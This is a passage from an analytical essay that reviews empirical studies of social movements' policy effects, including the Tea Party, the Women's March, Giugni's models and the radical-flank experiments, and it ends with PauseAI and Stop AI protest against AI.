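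*Age for Leisure?* (Amenta, Caren and Olasky, 2005) analysed payments across the states in the 1930s and 1940s while controlling for public opinion, which critics had suspected was the true cause of gains credited to movements. It found that the pension movement directly influenced policy, and the results supported the model. Amenta and Elliott later criticised the study for averaging generosity from 1936 to 1949, which hides the difference between the early years, when movements seem to have succeeded without Democrats, and the later years, when they seem to have needed them.

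The 2005 study also examined a 1939 Senate vote on generous pensions for the elderly and found that the movement had influenced it. This was almost certainly the vote of 12 July (Voteview, *76th Congress > Senate > Vote 61*). Joshua Lee, a Democrat from Oklahoma, proposed a federal pension of $40 a month for every citizen aged 60 or over who was not working. That was about twice the average payment and close to what the typical poll respondent favoured. It lost by 16 votes to 55.

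Some of those 16 senators may have voted for the pension because of the Townsend clubs, but the proposal fell 20 votes short of a majority. A movement can have a real statistical effect on how officials vote without changing the outcome. Congress did increase federal funding for old-age assistance that year by matching state payments up to a higher limit, even though the 1938 elections had given a conservative coalition of Republicans and southern Democrats the upper hand. The movement's demands were part of the pressure for this increase, but the Roosevelt administration and the Republicans each had their own reasons for reopening the Social Security Act.

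The movement had less success in changing how people thought about old age. In a follow-up study, Amenta (2022) found that it only sometimes influenced ideas about old-age policy, and that some of its actions backfired.

### The Tea Party rallies of 2009

Comparisons between states leave some doubt about whether a movement changed politics or grew where politics already suited it. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) used rainfall to address this problem. On 15 April 2009, the income tax filing deadline, between 440,000 and 810,000 people joined Tea Party rallies in more than 500 places. Democrats held the presidency and both houses of Congress, so the movement was protesting against a government that opposed its aims.

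People are less likely to attend a rally in the rain, and whether it rains on a given day has nothing to do with local politics. Madestam and colleagues compared 588 counties that had at least a tenth of an inch of rain on the day of the rallies with 2,170 that did not, controlling for how often it usually rains in April, past election results and demographics. Rain roughly halved attendance. The two groups of counties had voted alike before the rallies, so later differences between them can be attributed to the weather that day. If rain mattered only because it kept people at home, those differences also show what the missing protesters would have achieved.

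In 2010, the dry counties had about 13 percent more local Tea Party organisers than the wet ones, and about twice as many people turned out for the next year's Tax Day rallies. In October 2010, 12 percent of people nationally strongly supported the movement, and the share was about 6 percentage points higher in dry congressional districts than in wet ones. In that November's House elections, the share of the population voting Republican was 1 percentage point higher in dry counties, while the Democratic vote hardly differed. Madestam and colleagues estimate that each additional protester led to about 12 additional Republican votes.

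After the first rallies, Tea Party groups put most of their effort into raising money, building local chapters and taking part in party politics. The rallies seem to have helped by bringing together people who then did this work. A rally alone is not assertive action in the sense used here, because it does not threaten any official's seat. But in the terms of the earlier example, a well-attended rally in 2009 raised p, the probability that officials assign to a later electoral threat.

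Madestam and colleagues also looked at how members of the House voted. The American Conservative Union, a lobbying group, rates members from 0 to 100 by how often they take the conservative side on selected bills. In 2010, members from districts with rained-out rallies scored 3 to 4 points lower than members from dry districts. The rating used 24 votes, so the difference is about one vote a year. The average gap between Republicans and Democrats was about 85 points.

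This is close to direct evidence that pressure changes votes in Congress, but the estimate combines members of both parties. It could reflect Democrats giving way to a movement they disliked, or Republicans who already agreed with the movement shifting a little further in its direction. Only the first would show that pressure can move officials who don't sympathize with a movement. Madestam and colleagues add that many of the bills would have passed anyway, and Congress did pass the Affordable Care Act, the Obama administration's health-care law, in 2010.

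The study did find that Democrats, but not Republicans, were about 9 percentage points more likely to retire before the 2010 election if the rally in their district had stayed dry. A movement can get what it wants by driving opponents out as well as by persuading them to give in. This estimate needs caution because only 4.7 percent of the 256 Democrats in the analysis retired, which is about a dozen people, and the estimated effect is about twice that rate.

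#### How firm are the Tea Party results?

The estimate of 12 votes per protester depends on rain having affected votes only through attendance. Madestam and colleagues concede that rain may also have dampened the mood of those who came. Local papers in rainy areas also ran about one fewer article on the Tea Party that week, a drop of 20 to 25 percent, so some of the 12 votes may be due to news coverage rather than attendance. This does not undermine the broader finding that the success of the first rallies mattered, because a successful rally normally includes a cheerful crowd and a report in the local paper.

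Neighbouring counties also tend to get the same weather, so the 2,758 counties are not 2,758 separate tests, and rain could by chance have fallen on a region that was about to change its politics anyway. To check, Madestam and colleagues ran the same analysis with rain on 627 April dates between 1980 and 2008, when the weather could not have affected a Tea Party rally. For the Republican share of the vote, 9.1 percent of these dates produced an effect, in either direction, at least as large as the one for the day of the rallies. The figure was also 9.1 percent for 2010 voting records in Congress, and 2.9 percent for all the outcomes taken together. The whole pattern is hard to explain by chance, but the results for elections and for votes in Congress are each less secure than the main estimates suggest.

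MichaelDickens (2025), in *Do Protests Work?*, reviewed the natural experiments on protest and came to a similar view. He rates the Tea Party study as high quality, but notes that these checks suggest somewhat inflated results. He discloses that he has donated to PauseAI US, which organises protests about AI, and that he would prefer to find that protests work.

### The Women's March of 2017

About three million people joined the Women's March on 21 January 2017, the day after Donald Trump took office with Republican majorities in both houses of Congress. Larreboure and González (2021), in *The Impact of the Women’s March on the U.S. House Election*, tried to repeat the Tea Party design but found that rain did not predict how many people marched. They then used an algorithm to find the best predictor among 50 weather measures, which was temperature relative to the county's January norm. Attendance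 was lower where the day was unusually warm, and they suggest this may be because people found other things to do outdoors.

A one-standard-deviation rise in this measure cut attendance by 0.43 percent of the population, compared with average attendance of about 1 percent. Searching through 50 measures after the first one failed makes a chance finding more likely. Larreboure and González guard against this by showing that temperatures on the same date in earlier years predicted neither attendance at the march nor the 2018 results.

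By one estimate, an extra 1 percent of a county's population on the march raised women's share of the vote in the 2018 House elections by about 10 percentage points and turnout by about 1.5 points. Republican and Democratic women gained about equally, and the Democratic Party's overall share did not change.

This was a success by one of the movement's declared goals, since the organisations leading the follow-up marches in January 2018 had set out to register a million voters and help elect more women. But it did not measurably punish the governing party, because Republicans as a group lost no votes where more people had marched. Republicans who disliked the marchers' demands therefore had no added reason to fear the Democrats, though at most the men among them might have had to worry about competition from Republican women.

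The size of the effect is also uncertain. Larreboure and González calculate that one of their three main results would no longer be distinguishable from zero if as little as 18 percent of the weather's apparent effect on the election came through something other than the march. For the other two, the threshold is nearly half. They also describe their estimate for women and minority candidates together, about 13 points, as remarkably similar to the Tea Party figure of 12.59. MichaelDickens points out that the Tea Party figure measures votes as a share of the whole population, and that the comparable figure for the share of votes cast is 18.81.

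Another difficulty is that a county's voters can vote for women only if women are on the ballot, so the estimates may reflect the parties' choice of candidates as well as voters' preferences. Moresi's *The Impact of the 2017 Women’s March on Female Political Representation* compared places by their distance from a march. It found that more conservative women entered Republican primaries near the protests, but this did not lead to electoral wins. Democratic women ran and won in greater numbers whether or not there had been a march nearby. Moresi credits the Democratic Party's better coordination of its candidates.

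Other research disagrees about whether the marches lost Republicans votes, the loss a hostile official would care about most. An early draft by Pinckney (2019), which also used an instrument for march size, found that larger marches significantly increased the Democratic vote share in 2018. Larreboure and González's paper is later and more developed, which is a reason to give its null result more weight, but the two studies reached different answers about the same marches and the same election.

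## Why do some studies find that pressure fails without allies?

By one careful estimate, the Women's March did not reduce the governing party's vote. This is consistent with the work of Marco Giugni, the political sociologist whose formula leaves out assertive action. In *Useless Protest?* (2007), he argues that protesters are a minority with little power, so policy change usually starts inside government or with shifts of opinion among far more people than any movement can mobilise. He compares three models of how a movement might still affect policy.

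- In the **direct-effect model**, the movement changes policy by its own strength, without outside help.
- In the **indirect-effect model**, it first wins over politicians or the public, who then bring about the change.
- In the **joint-effect model**, it changes policy only if it is active while it also has political allies, favourable public opinion or both.

Giugni favours the third model, the joint-effect model, especially the version that requires both allies and supportive public opinion. The second model would be more encouraging for a movement with few allies in office, because the movement could create the support it lacks. Under the joint-effect model, that support must already exist when the movement acts.

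Giugni considers the political mediation model a forerunner of his own, but the two models differ on what assertive action can achieve in unfavorable conditions.

### Substitution and amplification

If assertive action can substitute for sympathetic officials, it is worth most where there are none. If movements only amplify existing support, it is worth most where allies already hold office. These invented success rates show the difference:

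| | No allies in office | Allies in office |
|---|---|---|
| **Limited pressure** | 1% on either view | 50% on either view |
| **Assertive action** | Substitution: 40%; amplification: 4% | Substitution: 55%; amplification: 80% |

For a movement without allies, adding assertive action raises the chance of success by 39 percentage points under substitution and by 3 under amplification. With allies, the gains are 5 points under substitution and 30 under amplification.

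Researchers can tell the two views apart by subtracting the gain without allies from the gain with them. This difference, which statisticians call an interaction, is 5 − 39 = −34 under substitution and 30 − 3 = 27 under amplification. Context matters under both views, so researchers need the sign of the interaction to distinguish them.

### American protest from 1975 to 1995

Giugni tested his models on the American ecology, antinuclear and peace movements. He counted demonstrations, blockades, occupations and violent protests reported in the Sunday and Monday editions of The New York Times, and compared each year's count with the change in policy a year later. He measured policy by federal and state environmental spending, nuclear power's share of electricity, construction permits for nuclear plants, and defence spending. He measured allies by the Democrats' share of seats in Congress and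 by the number of public statements politicians made supporting the movement's goals, and he used polls to measure public opinion.

The table gives some of his results as standardised coefficients, where 0 means no relationship and values further from 0 mean a stronger one. "Allies" here means supportive statements. An asterisk marks a result that would turn up less than one time in ten if there were no real relationship. A positive figure in the first column and negative figures in the other two would indicate success for the movements.

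| Present in the previous year | Federal environmental spending | Nuclear share of electricity | Defence spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | 0.02 | −0.31 | 0.45* |
| Protest and allies | 0.48* | −0.29 | 0.32 |
| Protest and favourable opinion | 0.17 | −0.49* | 0.35 |
| All three | 0.66* | −0.44* | 0.29 |

Protest alone achieved nothing measurable for the ecology, antinuclear or peace movements. Defence spending grew faster after years with many peace protests, but Reagan's military build-up had provoked many of those protests, so the correlation probably reflects the build-up's effect on protest. Nor did protest seem to work indirectly by changing public opinion, on which it had no detectable effect. The ecology movement seems to have needed allies, and the antinuclear movement favourable opinion. The peace movement gained nothing even when it had allies, favourable opinion or both.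 Giugni and Passy (1998) had reached the same conclusion in an earlier working paper, *Social movements and policy change*, but they studied the same three movements over the same years, so the two studies count as one test.

The evidence is weaker than it appears in the table. Each figure is based on 16 to 20 yearly observations, with no controls. Giugni tested 25 combinations of protest with allies, opinion or both. Six passed his threshold, including one in the wrong direction, and two or three would pass by chance alone.

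He also measured joint presence by multiplying the conditions together, without including each one separately in the model. A year with 10 protests and 2 supportive statements therefore scores the same as a year with 2 protests and 10 statements. Supportive statements alone had a coefficient of 0.37 for federal environmental spending, and opinion alone had 0.34, though neither was statistically significant. Allies and opinion may have produced most of the 0.66 with little help from protest, which would mean that protest has less influence than the joint-effect model implies.

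The kind of ally mattered too. When Giugni measured allies by Democratic seats instead of politicians' public statements, the results for the ecology movement almost disappeared. Politicians who publicly supported the environment seem to have helped the movement more than a large number of nominally friendly legislators did.

Giugni argues that adding controls would probably shrink the effects further. Controls often do, but here they could increase the effects instead. Environmental protest grew under Republican presidents and fell when Democrats returned, so protest was most common when the government was least willing to spend. If protest prevented deeper cuts, this comparison would not show it. Giugni acknowledges that a movement may regard the absence of change as a success.

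Most of the study concerns protest, which threatens few officials with a loss. Its closest test of assertive action is a separate check on campaign money that movement-linked committees spent on friendly candidates. This spending had no significant effect on policy under any of the three models. Giugni calls the measure very crude, and it leaves out efforts to defeat opponents, but the result still doesn't support the prescription.

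### Thirty episodes in three countries

Giugni and Yamasaki (2009), in *The Policy Impact of Social Movements*, re-examined data on the same three movements in Italy, Switzerland and the United States. They used qualitative comparative analysis, the method behind the pension formula, in a simpler form that scores every condition as present or absent. They picked 30 episodes in which protest was clearly above or below its usual level, then checked whether policy had changed direction two years later, or five years later for nuclear energy.

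They conclude that mobilisation alone did not bring about policy change in any policy area or country, which they take as support for the joint-effect model. Their published data look less favourable to it when sorted by protest and allies, with the cut-offs they used to compare movements:

| | Few allies | Many allies |
|---|---|---|
| **High protest** | Policy changed in 4 of 9 episodes | Policy changed in 1 of 5 |
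| **Low protest** | Policy changed in 2 of 9 | Policy changed in 4 of 7 |

More protest was associated with more change where allies were few, and with less change where they were many. This negative interaction is what we would expect if protest and allies substitute for each other.

These results are a weak basis for a general rule. Three of the four successes in the top left cell concern the environment, so the pattern may reflect the issue more than the allies. The cut-offs also matter a great deal, since Swiss left-wing parties counted as few allies with 25 percent of the seats in 1985–86 but as many with 27 percent in 1976–77. The measure also counts potential allies, whether or not they helped.

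In the environmental cases, the result depends heavily on how the researchers defined favourable public opinion. In Switzerland in 1985–86 and the United States in 1987–90, policy changed after high protest, apparently without help from allies or public opinion, both of which the researchers scored as unfavourable. But 54 percent of the Swiss and 58 percent of Americans wanted more environmental spending, and the researchers counted opinion as favourable only above 63 percent. Most people would say that these movements had public support.

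Conversely, the antinuclear movements of 1977–79 in Switzerland and the United States had high levels of protest, favourable public opinion and many allies, but the researchers recorded no policy change in either country. The joint-effect model predicts success under these conditions. The measure of policy change may be flawed, because it tracks how much nuclear power a country produces, and plants already under construction can keep that rising for years. Giugni himself writes that the American nuclear industry nearly collapsed after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

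Italy's antinuclear campaign of 1986 is the clearest example of success without initial allies. Nearly all the Italian parties supported nuclear power until the Chernobyl disaster that April. Protest and public hostility then surged, and a referendum was due in 1987. The major parties turned against nuclear power. The Christian Democrats were the last to do so, hoping to make the referendum matter less. The vote led to a moratorium that ended Italy's nuclear plans. The referendum put the parties at risk of opposing a popular cause and losing, which is close to what assertive action is supposed to do. But the movement also benefited from a nuclear disaster, which no organisation can plan for.

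Switzerland adopted a ten-year nuclear moratorium by referendum in 1990, when protest was low but the public and a steady bloc of left-wing legislators opposed nuclear power. By then the dispute had moved from occupied building sites into hearings, parliament and referendums. Giugni and Yamasaki conclude that protest was no longer necessary.

### Other tests

#### Women's suffrage

Movements do not appear at random, which complicates every comparison of this kind. In *Signals or Mixed Signals* (2007), a study of the American campaign for women's votes, Cornwall, King and colleagues first estimated what made a state likely to have a suffrage organisation in a given year. Then, for states that had one and where legislators had introduced a suffrage bill, they estimated what made the bill likely to pass one house.

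Suffragists and legislators responded differently to the same conditions. Suffragists organised where they saw a chance of change, but legislators were more cautious and thought about their careers. Legislators responded when they believed the suffragists were politically powerful, or when social and cultural change suggested a demand for reform. Amenta and colleagues' review of the field summarises the study as finding that the movement had no effect in the states where it was mobilised, because conditions there were better suited to organising than to gaining influence.

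A movement may therefore be strongest where it is least likely to win, and simple comparisons will then make pressure look useless. The legislators' behaviour also fits the earlier account of sanctions, though women without votes could apply them only through others. The political scientist Dawn Langan Teele similarly concludes that suffrage reform needed both activism and politicians with an electoral reason to grant it.

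#### The Equal Rights Amendment

In 1972, Congress proposed the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have written equality of the sexes into the US Constitution. It needed approval from 38 states but had not received it by the 1982 deadline. The sociologists Sarah Soule and Susan Olzak studied how quickly states approved it. Strickland (2025) reports in *Who Stopped the Equal Rights Amendment?* that they found one of the women's organisations supporting the amendment was more effective in legislatures with more Democrats, and opposing groups were more effective in those with more Republicans. Allies in the legislature therefore amplified the efforts of both sides.

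Strickland instead matched 6,952 individual votes cast by state legislators between 1973 and 1982 with records of registered lobbyists. Lobbying was unrelated to how Democrats voted, even though they were the more sympathetic party. Among Republicans, each additional lobbyist for the amendment was associated with about 5 percent higher odds of a yes vote relative to other legislators, and each opposing lobbyist with 1.7 percent lower odds.

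This looks more like substitution, but lobbying is only a limited form of pressure. Many Republicans were also open to persuasion, since their party's platform had endorsed the amendment for decades before 1980. Lobbyists concentrated on states they thought they could win, which could explain part of the correlation. Strickland concludes that lobbying on either side probably did not change the amendment's outcome.

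The last vote in Illinois shows that a movement can be far from winning even when most legislators support it. In June 1982 the state senate voted 31 to 27 in favour, but approval required a three-fifths majority. Activists in the gallery then chanted that they would vote in November, but that election would come too late to change the result.

#### Broader evidence

In *The Role of Social Movements in the Macro Political System*, Petrow covers much the same years as Giugni but combines many liberal causes. He counted attendance at liberal protests in Washington in each quarter from 1972 to 1995. Bigger turnouts moved public opinion and voting in Congress in a liberal direction. The effect on opinion was stronger when more voters were Democrats, and the effect on Congress was stronger when Democrats held more seats. These positive interactions are among the clearest evidence for amplification.

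Petrow's results also contradict Giugni's finding that protest leaves opinion unchanged. A single movement's effect may be too small to detect in a short time series, while the combined effect of many movements is detectable. Petrow also weighted protests by attendance, so a march of 200,000 counted for far more than a picket of 20, whereas Giugni counted each as one event.

Katrin Uba's meta-analysis, *The Contextual Dependence of Movement Outcomes* (2010), pooled articles published between 1990 and 2007 in eleven sociology and political science journals. In general, studies that took public opinion into account found direct effects of movements on policy about as often as other studies did. They should have stopped finding them if the apparent effects came only from public opinion, so this counts against the part of the joint-effect model that makes favourable opinion essential. Studies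 that took account of the political regime, meaning whether a country is democratic, were less likely to find a direct effect, but this is little evidence on whether it matters which party governs. Uba also included interest groups, which often have access to officials that movements lack.

The dispute over allies tends to leave out how well a movement makes its case. Daniel Cress and David Snow studied homeless organisations in American cities and found that a movement needed to identify a problem convincingly and offer a credible solution. Homeless people have little money and few votes, so they are an unlikely group to threaten officials. Their organisations could still control the quality of their case, whoever sat on the city council.

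### What the tally of 50 movements can settle

Amenta and colleagues found 47 positive effects that depended on some other factor, including 18 that depended on partisan context, 11 on tactics and 6 on the stage a bill had reached. This tally rules out a simple direct-effect model for most of the movements studied. It does not show that allies were necessary, because an effect that grows when opponents govern would also count as depending on partisan context.

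The review's coding is also open to question. It lists Giugni's 2007 article and Soule and Olzak's article as having tested for interactions and found none that were significant. But Giugni reports several significant interactions, and Strickland describes Soule and Olzak's results as depending on party.

Big movements also have a better record than others. Three of 24 analyses of the labour, black civil rights and feminist movements found weak or no influence. For all other movements, 13 of 30 analyses found weak, negative or no influence.

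### Necessary is not the same as likely to work

As first worded, the prescription is only that assertive action is necessary in a bad context, and a necessary tactic can still fail most of the time.

The amplification figures in the first table are an example. Suppose that 100 movements without allies rely on limited pressure and one succeeds, while another 100 take assertive action and four succeed. Assertive action fails 96 times out of 100, but it accounts for four of the five successes, so it looks almost indispensable to anyone who studies only the successful movements.

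Giugni's results count mainly against the claim that assertive action is likely to succeed, and so against the stronger 2019 pension formula. They do little to refute the claim that such action is necessary. For very ambitious national goals, Amenta's group come close to Giugni's view, since their five conditions include a favourable partisan context.

### The hardest policy areas

Giugni expected some demands to fail more often no matter who governs, for two reasons. Governments have less freedom in foreign policy, where other states constrain them, and they resist harder when a demand touches what they regard as core national interests. He therefore expected the peace movement to have the most trouble, the antinuclear movement somewhat less and the ecology movement the least. The peace movement did fare worst, but the antinuclear movement did about as well as the ecology movement, so the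 evidence for the second reason was weaker within domestic policy.

The earlier list of hard issues from the review by Amenta and colleagues also includes military matters and issues where high material stakes draw powerful opponents. In the worked example's terms, c is high for these issues. Winning cheaper school lunches with an electoral campaign therefore does not show that the same campaign would cut a weapons programme.

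The review cites a study by Doug McAdam and Yang Su, who found that protests against the Vietnam War had only marginal influence. They argued that this was because the movement could not threaten elites and persuade the public at the same time. Other researchers have found that antiwar movements had some influence, so the obstacles are large but can sometimes be overcome.

### Can both views be right?

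Much of the disagreement comes from researchers studying different things, a long-standing problem in research on political opportunity. Meyer and Minkoff (2004) found that results in that field varied with the outcome studied and with researchers' assumptions about how opportunities work.

One difference between the studies is the issue at stake. Pressure can most plausibly substitute for allies when the demand is like old-age pensions, where a politician who gave way made few enemies. The peace movement faced a large defence industry and a president committed to a military build-up, and it won nothing measurable even with allies.

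Differences in measurement also explain much of the disagreement. The pension studies looked at endorsed candidates and ballot initiatives, while Giugni mostly counted protests, so his finding that protest failed without allies is compatible with the claim that electoral threats can succeed without them. The studies also define success differently. Amenta and Elliott asked which states paid generously over several years, while Giugni asked whether spending rose faster a year after a protest. A year is a short time for an electoral threat to take effect.

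A tactic's record in one period may be a poor guide to its effect in the next, even for the same movement. The pension campaign's assertive action seemed to substitute for a friendly government in the 1930s but not in the 1940s. The link between mass mobilisation and transitions to democracy has also changed over time. *Only a moment in time* (Dahl et al., 2026) finds a clear link from the early 1980s that peaked in the late 1990s and had vanished after the Arab Spring uprisings of the early 2010s.

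These differences do not fully resolve the conflict. Giugni's campaign-money result and the later pension result both concern electoral or ballot action, and neither shows it working without allies. The evidence for substitution comes mainly from a few states in the 1930s and from small comparisons such as the Italian and environmental cases. No study here tests a sustained electoral threat against hostile officials on an issue with powerful industrial opponents. On such an issue, amplification is the safer assumption, because the evidence that movements can manage without allies comes from much easier causes.

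## When does harder pressure backfire?

A campaign without allies can hurt its own cause by escalating. In the terms of the worked example, escalation backfires when it adds more to c, the loss an official expects from agreeing, than to p·s, the loss expected from refusing. It also backfires when it makes the policy less attractive and so lowers v. This can happen in four ways, which don't all apply to the same tactics.

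| Harm | Assertive action | Disruptive action | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **It alienates the public** | Little sign of it | Often costs the activists support, less often the cause | Cost the cause votes in 1968 |
| **It gives opponents a reason to organise or repress** | Mostly to organise | Both | Both, and most strongly |
| **It ties the issue to one party** | The main risk of electoral campaigns | Possible | Possible |
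| **It discredits moderate advocates** | Little sign of it | Experiments mostly find the opposite | Depends on whether the public can tell the groups apart |

### Losing the public

*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments comparing reactions to milder and more extreme protests by movements as different as animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump and opposition to abortion. The experiments had 3,399 participants in total, according to the psychology website Psyciencia. Extreme protests, such as vandalising property or blocking a highway, were those that people saw as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both. In all six experiments, participants supported a movement less when its protests were more extreme. They saw such actions as immoral, felt less emotional connection to the movement and identified with it less. The dilemma is that these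 actions can also put pressure on institutions and make a movement better known.

More recent experiments measure people's opinions of activists separately from their support for the cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies by Nylund and colleagues, one of 178 Australian psychology students and one of a politically representative sample of 511 people in Britain. Some participants read about a peaceful rally with placards, and others about activists who blockaded property and spray-painted it. The extreme tactics could turn people against the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that they reduced support for the wider climate movement or for climate action. Similarly, Joly, of the Free University of Berlin, found that people disliked mass obstruction but that it did not significantly change their support for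 the activists' goals. Officials who count votes should care more about support for the goals, because voters who dislike the protesters may still want the law.

Everyone in these experiments learns about the protest, whereas in real life most people never hear of a small march. Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, argues that a radical action may persuade fewer people per view but reach so many more that it gains more supporters overall. If a march reaches 100,000 people and persuades 2 percent of them, it gains 2,000 supporters. A blockade that reaches 2 million and persuades 1 percent gains 20,000. But if the blockade repels 1 percent, it loses 20,000. Ozden's argument therefore applies only to protests that make the average viewer more sympathetic.

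Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* describes preliminary results from a British study of how real news coverage of disruptive environmental protest affects environmental attitudes. The researchers collected every mainstream news article on such protest from the two years to October 2025. They drew 100 at random, favouring the most widely read, and showed them to a fairly representative sample of adults. The effects were mostly positive.

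Backlash can also fade. In 2023 the group Animal Rising disrupted the Grand National, Britain's biggest horse race. Rogers, Özden and colleagues polled the public about it and found mixed results. According to Faunalytics' *The Long-Term Impact Of A Disruptive Animal Rights Protest*, attitudes worsened at first but had recovered six months later. That recovery could come too late for a movement whose bill is up for a vote next month.

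### Riots and votes in the 1960s

The best-known evidence on violence comes from the political scientist Omar Wasow, who studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. He compared counties within 100 miles of a recent protest with similar counties farther away, often including only counties at least 90 percent white to see how the white majority reacted. Being near nonviolent protests raised the Democratic share of the presidential vote by about 1.6 percentage points, while being near violent ones lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

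To estimate the effect of violent protests, Wasow also used rainfall, as the Tea Party study did. After Martin Luther King was assassinated in April 1968, violence broke out at 137 protests, and Wasow used rainfall in the following week to estimate how the violence affected that November's vote. In the nearly all-white counties, it lowered the Democratic vote by between 5.6 and 7.9 points. Rainfall in other weeks of that April did not predict the vote. Simpler comparisons gave a smaller loss of 1.6 to 1.8 points. Even a loss of about 2 points could have changed the result. When Wasow simulated the 1968 election 10,000 times without the April violence, the Democrat Hubert Humphrey beat Richard Nixon in about three-quarters of the runs.

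His explanation is that protesters' tactics shape how newspapers describe their protests. Newspapers used the language of rights to report on nonviolent protests, even when the police attacked the marchers, and the language of riots and disorder to report on violent ones, even when the police held back.

MichaelDickens rates the study's rainfall evidence on violence as medium quality and its evidence on nonviolent protest as low quality, since peaceful marches may have taken place where voters were already moving towards the Democrats. Ryan Enos, another political scientist, cautions in Stanford Social Innovation Review that racial tension was near its peak in the 1960s and that the riots then did far more damage than recent unrest. His own research found that the 1992 Los Angeles riot moved voters in a liberal direction on some education ballot measures. The largest case suggests that violence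 can lose a cause a great many votes, but it does not always do so.

There is less reason to worry that lawful marches will backfire. However, MichaelDickens notes that the peaceful protests in the natural experiments he reviewed were all large and nationwide, so their demands cannot have been far outside accepted opinion. A small protest for something most people find strange might be more likely to backfire.

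### Giving opponents a reason to act

Harder pressure can also lead to repression. Wasow recounts that within a week of the first riots after King's death, Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1968 with an anti-riot measure that conservative legislators had backed. In Britain, even nonviolent disruption has led to new restrictions. *It's not just structural* (Saunders, Nadel and Walley, 2025) reports that new legislation has curtailed the more radical forms of environmental protest. A movement that relies on blockades can therefore lose its main tactic as well as public sympathy.

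A lawful electoral campaign gives a government much less excuse for repression, but it gives opponents a reason to raise money and run their own candidates, which increases c.

Even a movement that uses only lawful tactics can give its opponents an argument through its demands. The Townsend Plan's proposed pension of $200 a month was easy to remember and gave people a strong reason to join a club. It was also about ten times the average state pension in 1939, and about five times the $40 or so that the typical respondent favoured in the 1938 Gallup poll. The United States had roughly 10 million people over 60, so paying all of them would have cost about $24 billion a year, close to half the national income in the mid-1930s. Opponents could attack that total without discussing whether $40 a month was reasonable.

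The movement still seems to have raised pensions in some states despite its $200 demand. But Amenta found that it only sometimes influenced ideas about old-age policy, and the $200 figure may be part of the reason. The figure was good for recruiting people who already wanted a pension, but less useful for explaining the policy to everyone else.

### Tying the issue to one party

The risk that most directly affects the prescription is that harder pressure will tie the cause to one party. A movement facing an unsympathetic governing party needs to threaten that party's officials, and the simplest way is to support the opposition. The governing party's voters may then see the cause as belonging to the other side, so a legislator who agrees to the policy also has to worry about a primary challenge. Disruption can have a similar effect if one party defends the protesters and the other condemns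 them.

Felix De Simone, the organising director of PauseAI US, says in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that climate change became polarised in the United States and that AI campaigners must avoid the same outcome "at all costs". His group welcomes people with any worry about AI if they accept its proposed solutions, and he stresses bipartisan messaging.

AI has not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies, and campaigners have reason to keep it that way. To investigate why AI had not polarised people more, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran a survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy.

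It is hard to say how much polarisation would hurt a movement, because none of the research described here measured an issue's support in the other party before and after a movement took sides. The Tea Party gained influence while working almost entirely inside one party, but it benefited when that party won the House in 2010. Taking sides can increase a movement's influence when its party governs and reduce it when the other party does. A movement runs less of this risk if it threatens hostile officials through their own primaries or punishes opponents in both parties.

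### What a radical flank does to moderates

A radical flank is the part of a movement with more extreme tactics or demands than the rest. Moderates often fear that the public will judge them by it. But it can also help them, because a group that hands out leaflets looks more reasonable next to one that smashes windows.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested both possibilities in two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total. Each participant first read about one group in a movement. The researchers randomly varied whether the group's demands were moderate or radical, and whether its tactics were moderate or radical. Every participant then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

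In the first experiment, on animal rights, the radical tactics included blocking traffic and pouring animal blood and entrails over streets and meat trucks, and some activists advocated violence against farmers. These tactics lowered average support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99. Support for the moderate group rose from 5.01 to 5.25, about a quarter of the radicals' loss. In the second experiment, climate activists damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars. Support for the moderate climate group was 73.2 when participants read about these activists and 69.3 when they read about peaceful ones. Willingness to act for the moderates, such as by signing a petition, rose from 48.9 to 53.1. Support for animal rights and climate policies in general did not fall.

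In the first experiment, radical demands reduced support for the group that made them by 1.93 points, compared with 0.95 points for radical tactics. The demands did not clearly change support for the moderates in either experiment. This evidence suggests that a demand like $200 a month would have hurt the Townsend clubs without helping or harming groups that asked for less.

Other studies mostly support the contrast effect. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) reports the association in its title, but this does not prove that the protests caused the increase. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports two experiments, one on a British campaign about university catering (485 participants) and one on an American campaign against fracking (455 participants). A radical flank raised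 support for the moderates in the British experiment and lowered support for the radicals in the American one, where people who sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the choice of tactics.

Simpson and colleagues point out that their design may have encouraged participants to contrast the two groups. They read about one group after the other, and nobody suggested that the groups were secretly the same. If opponents could persuade the public that moderates and radicals were one organisation, the benefit could shrink or turn into harm. Moderates might increase the benefit by publicly distancing themselves from the radicals.

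A better public image may also help little if the people in charge stop cooperating. The sociologist Fabio Rojas studied Black student protest at American universities and found that more disruptive protests made it harder for sympathetic administrators to support the students' demands. For a movement that depends on a few allies in office, losing one could matter more than gaining a few points in a poll.

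#### Insulate Britain

The campaign group Insulate Britain may have helped its cause with unpopular tactics. It blocked major roads to demand better-insulated homes, and the public disliked the blockades. The group declared that its direct action had not achieved its goals. But Transformer reports that Social Change Lab, a protest research group, credits the blockades with drawing much more attention to home insulation. More moderate groups then gained traction, and policy changes followed.

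The sequence fits the contrast effect, but it does not establish how much the blockades contributed. British energy bills rose steeply in the months after the blockades began in autumn 2021, which would have drawn attention to insulation anyway. Insulate Britain's demand was also modest and familiar, and few people would have found it threatening. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, who cites the case, warns that violence can tarnish a whole movement and bring it down.

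### Threats and violence linked to AI activism

Most AI protest has been peaceful. Stop AI is a small San Francisco group that wants a permanent international ban on AI as capable as people. It favours nonviolent civil disobedience and has blocked office entrances and chained doors shut. PauseAI's code of conduct forbids violence and requires members to obey the law. Stop AI grew out of a partnership between two people who met through PauseAI and wanted to use direct action, which PauseAI did not allow.

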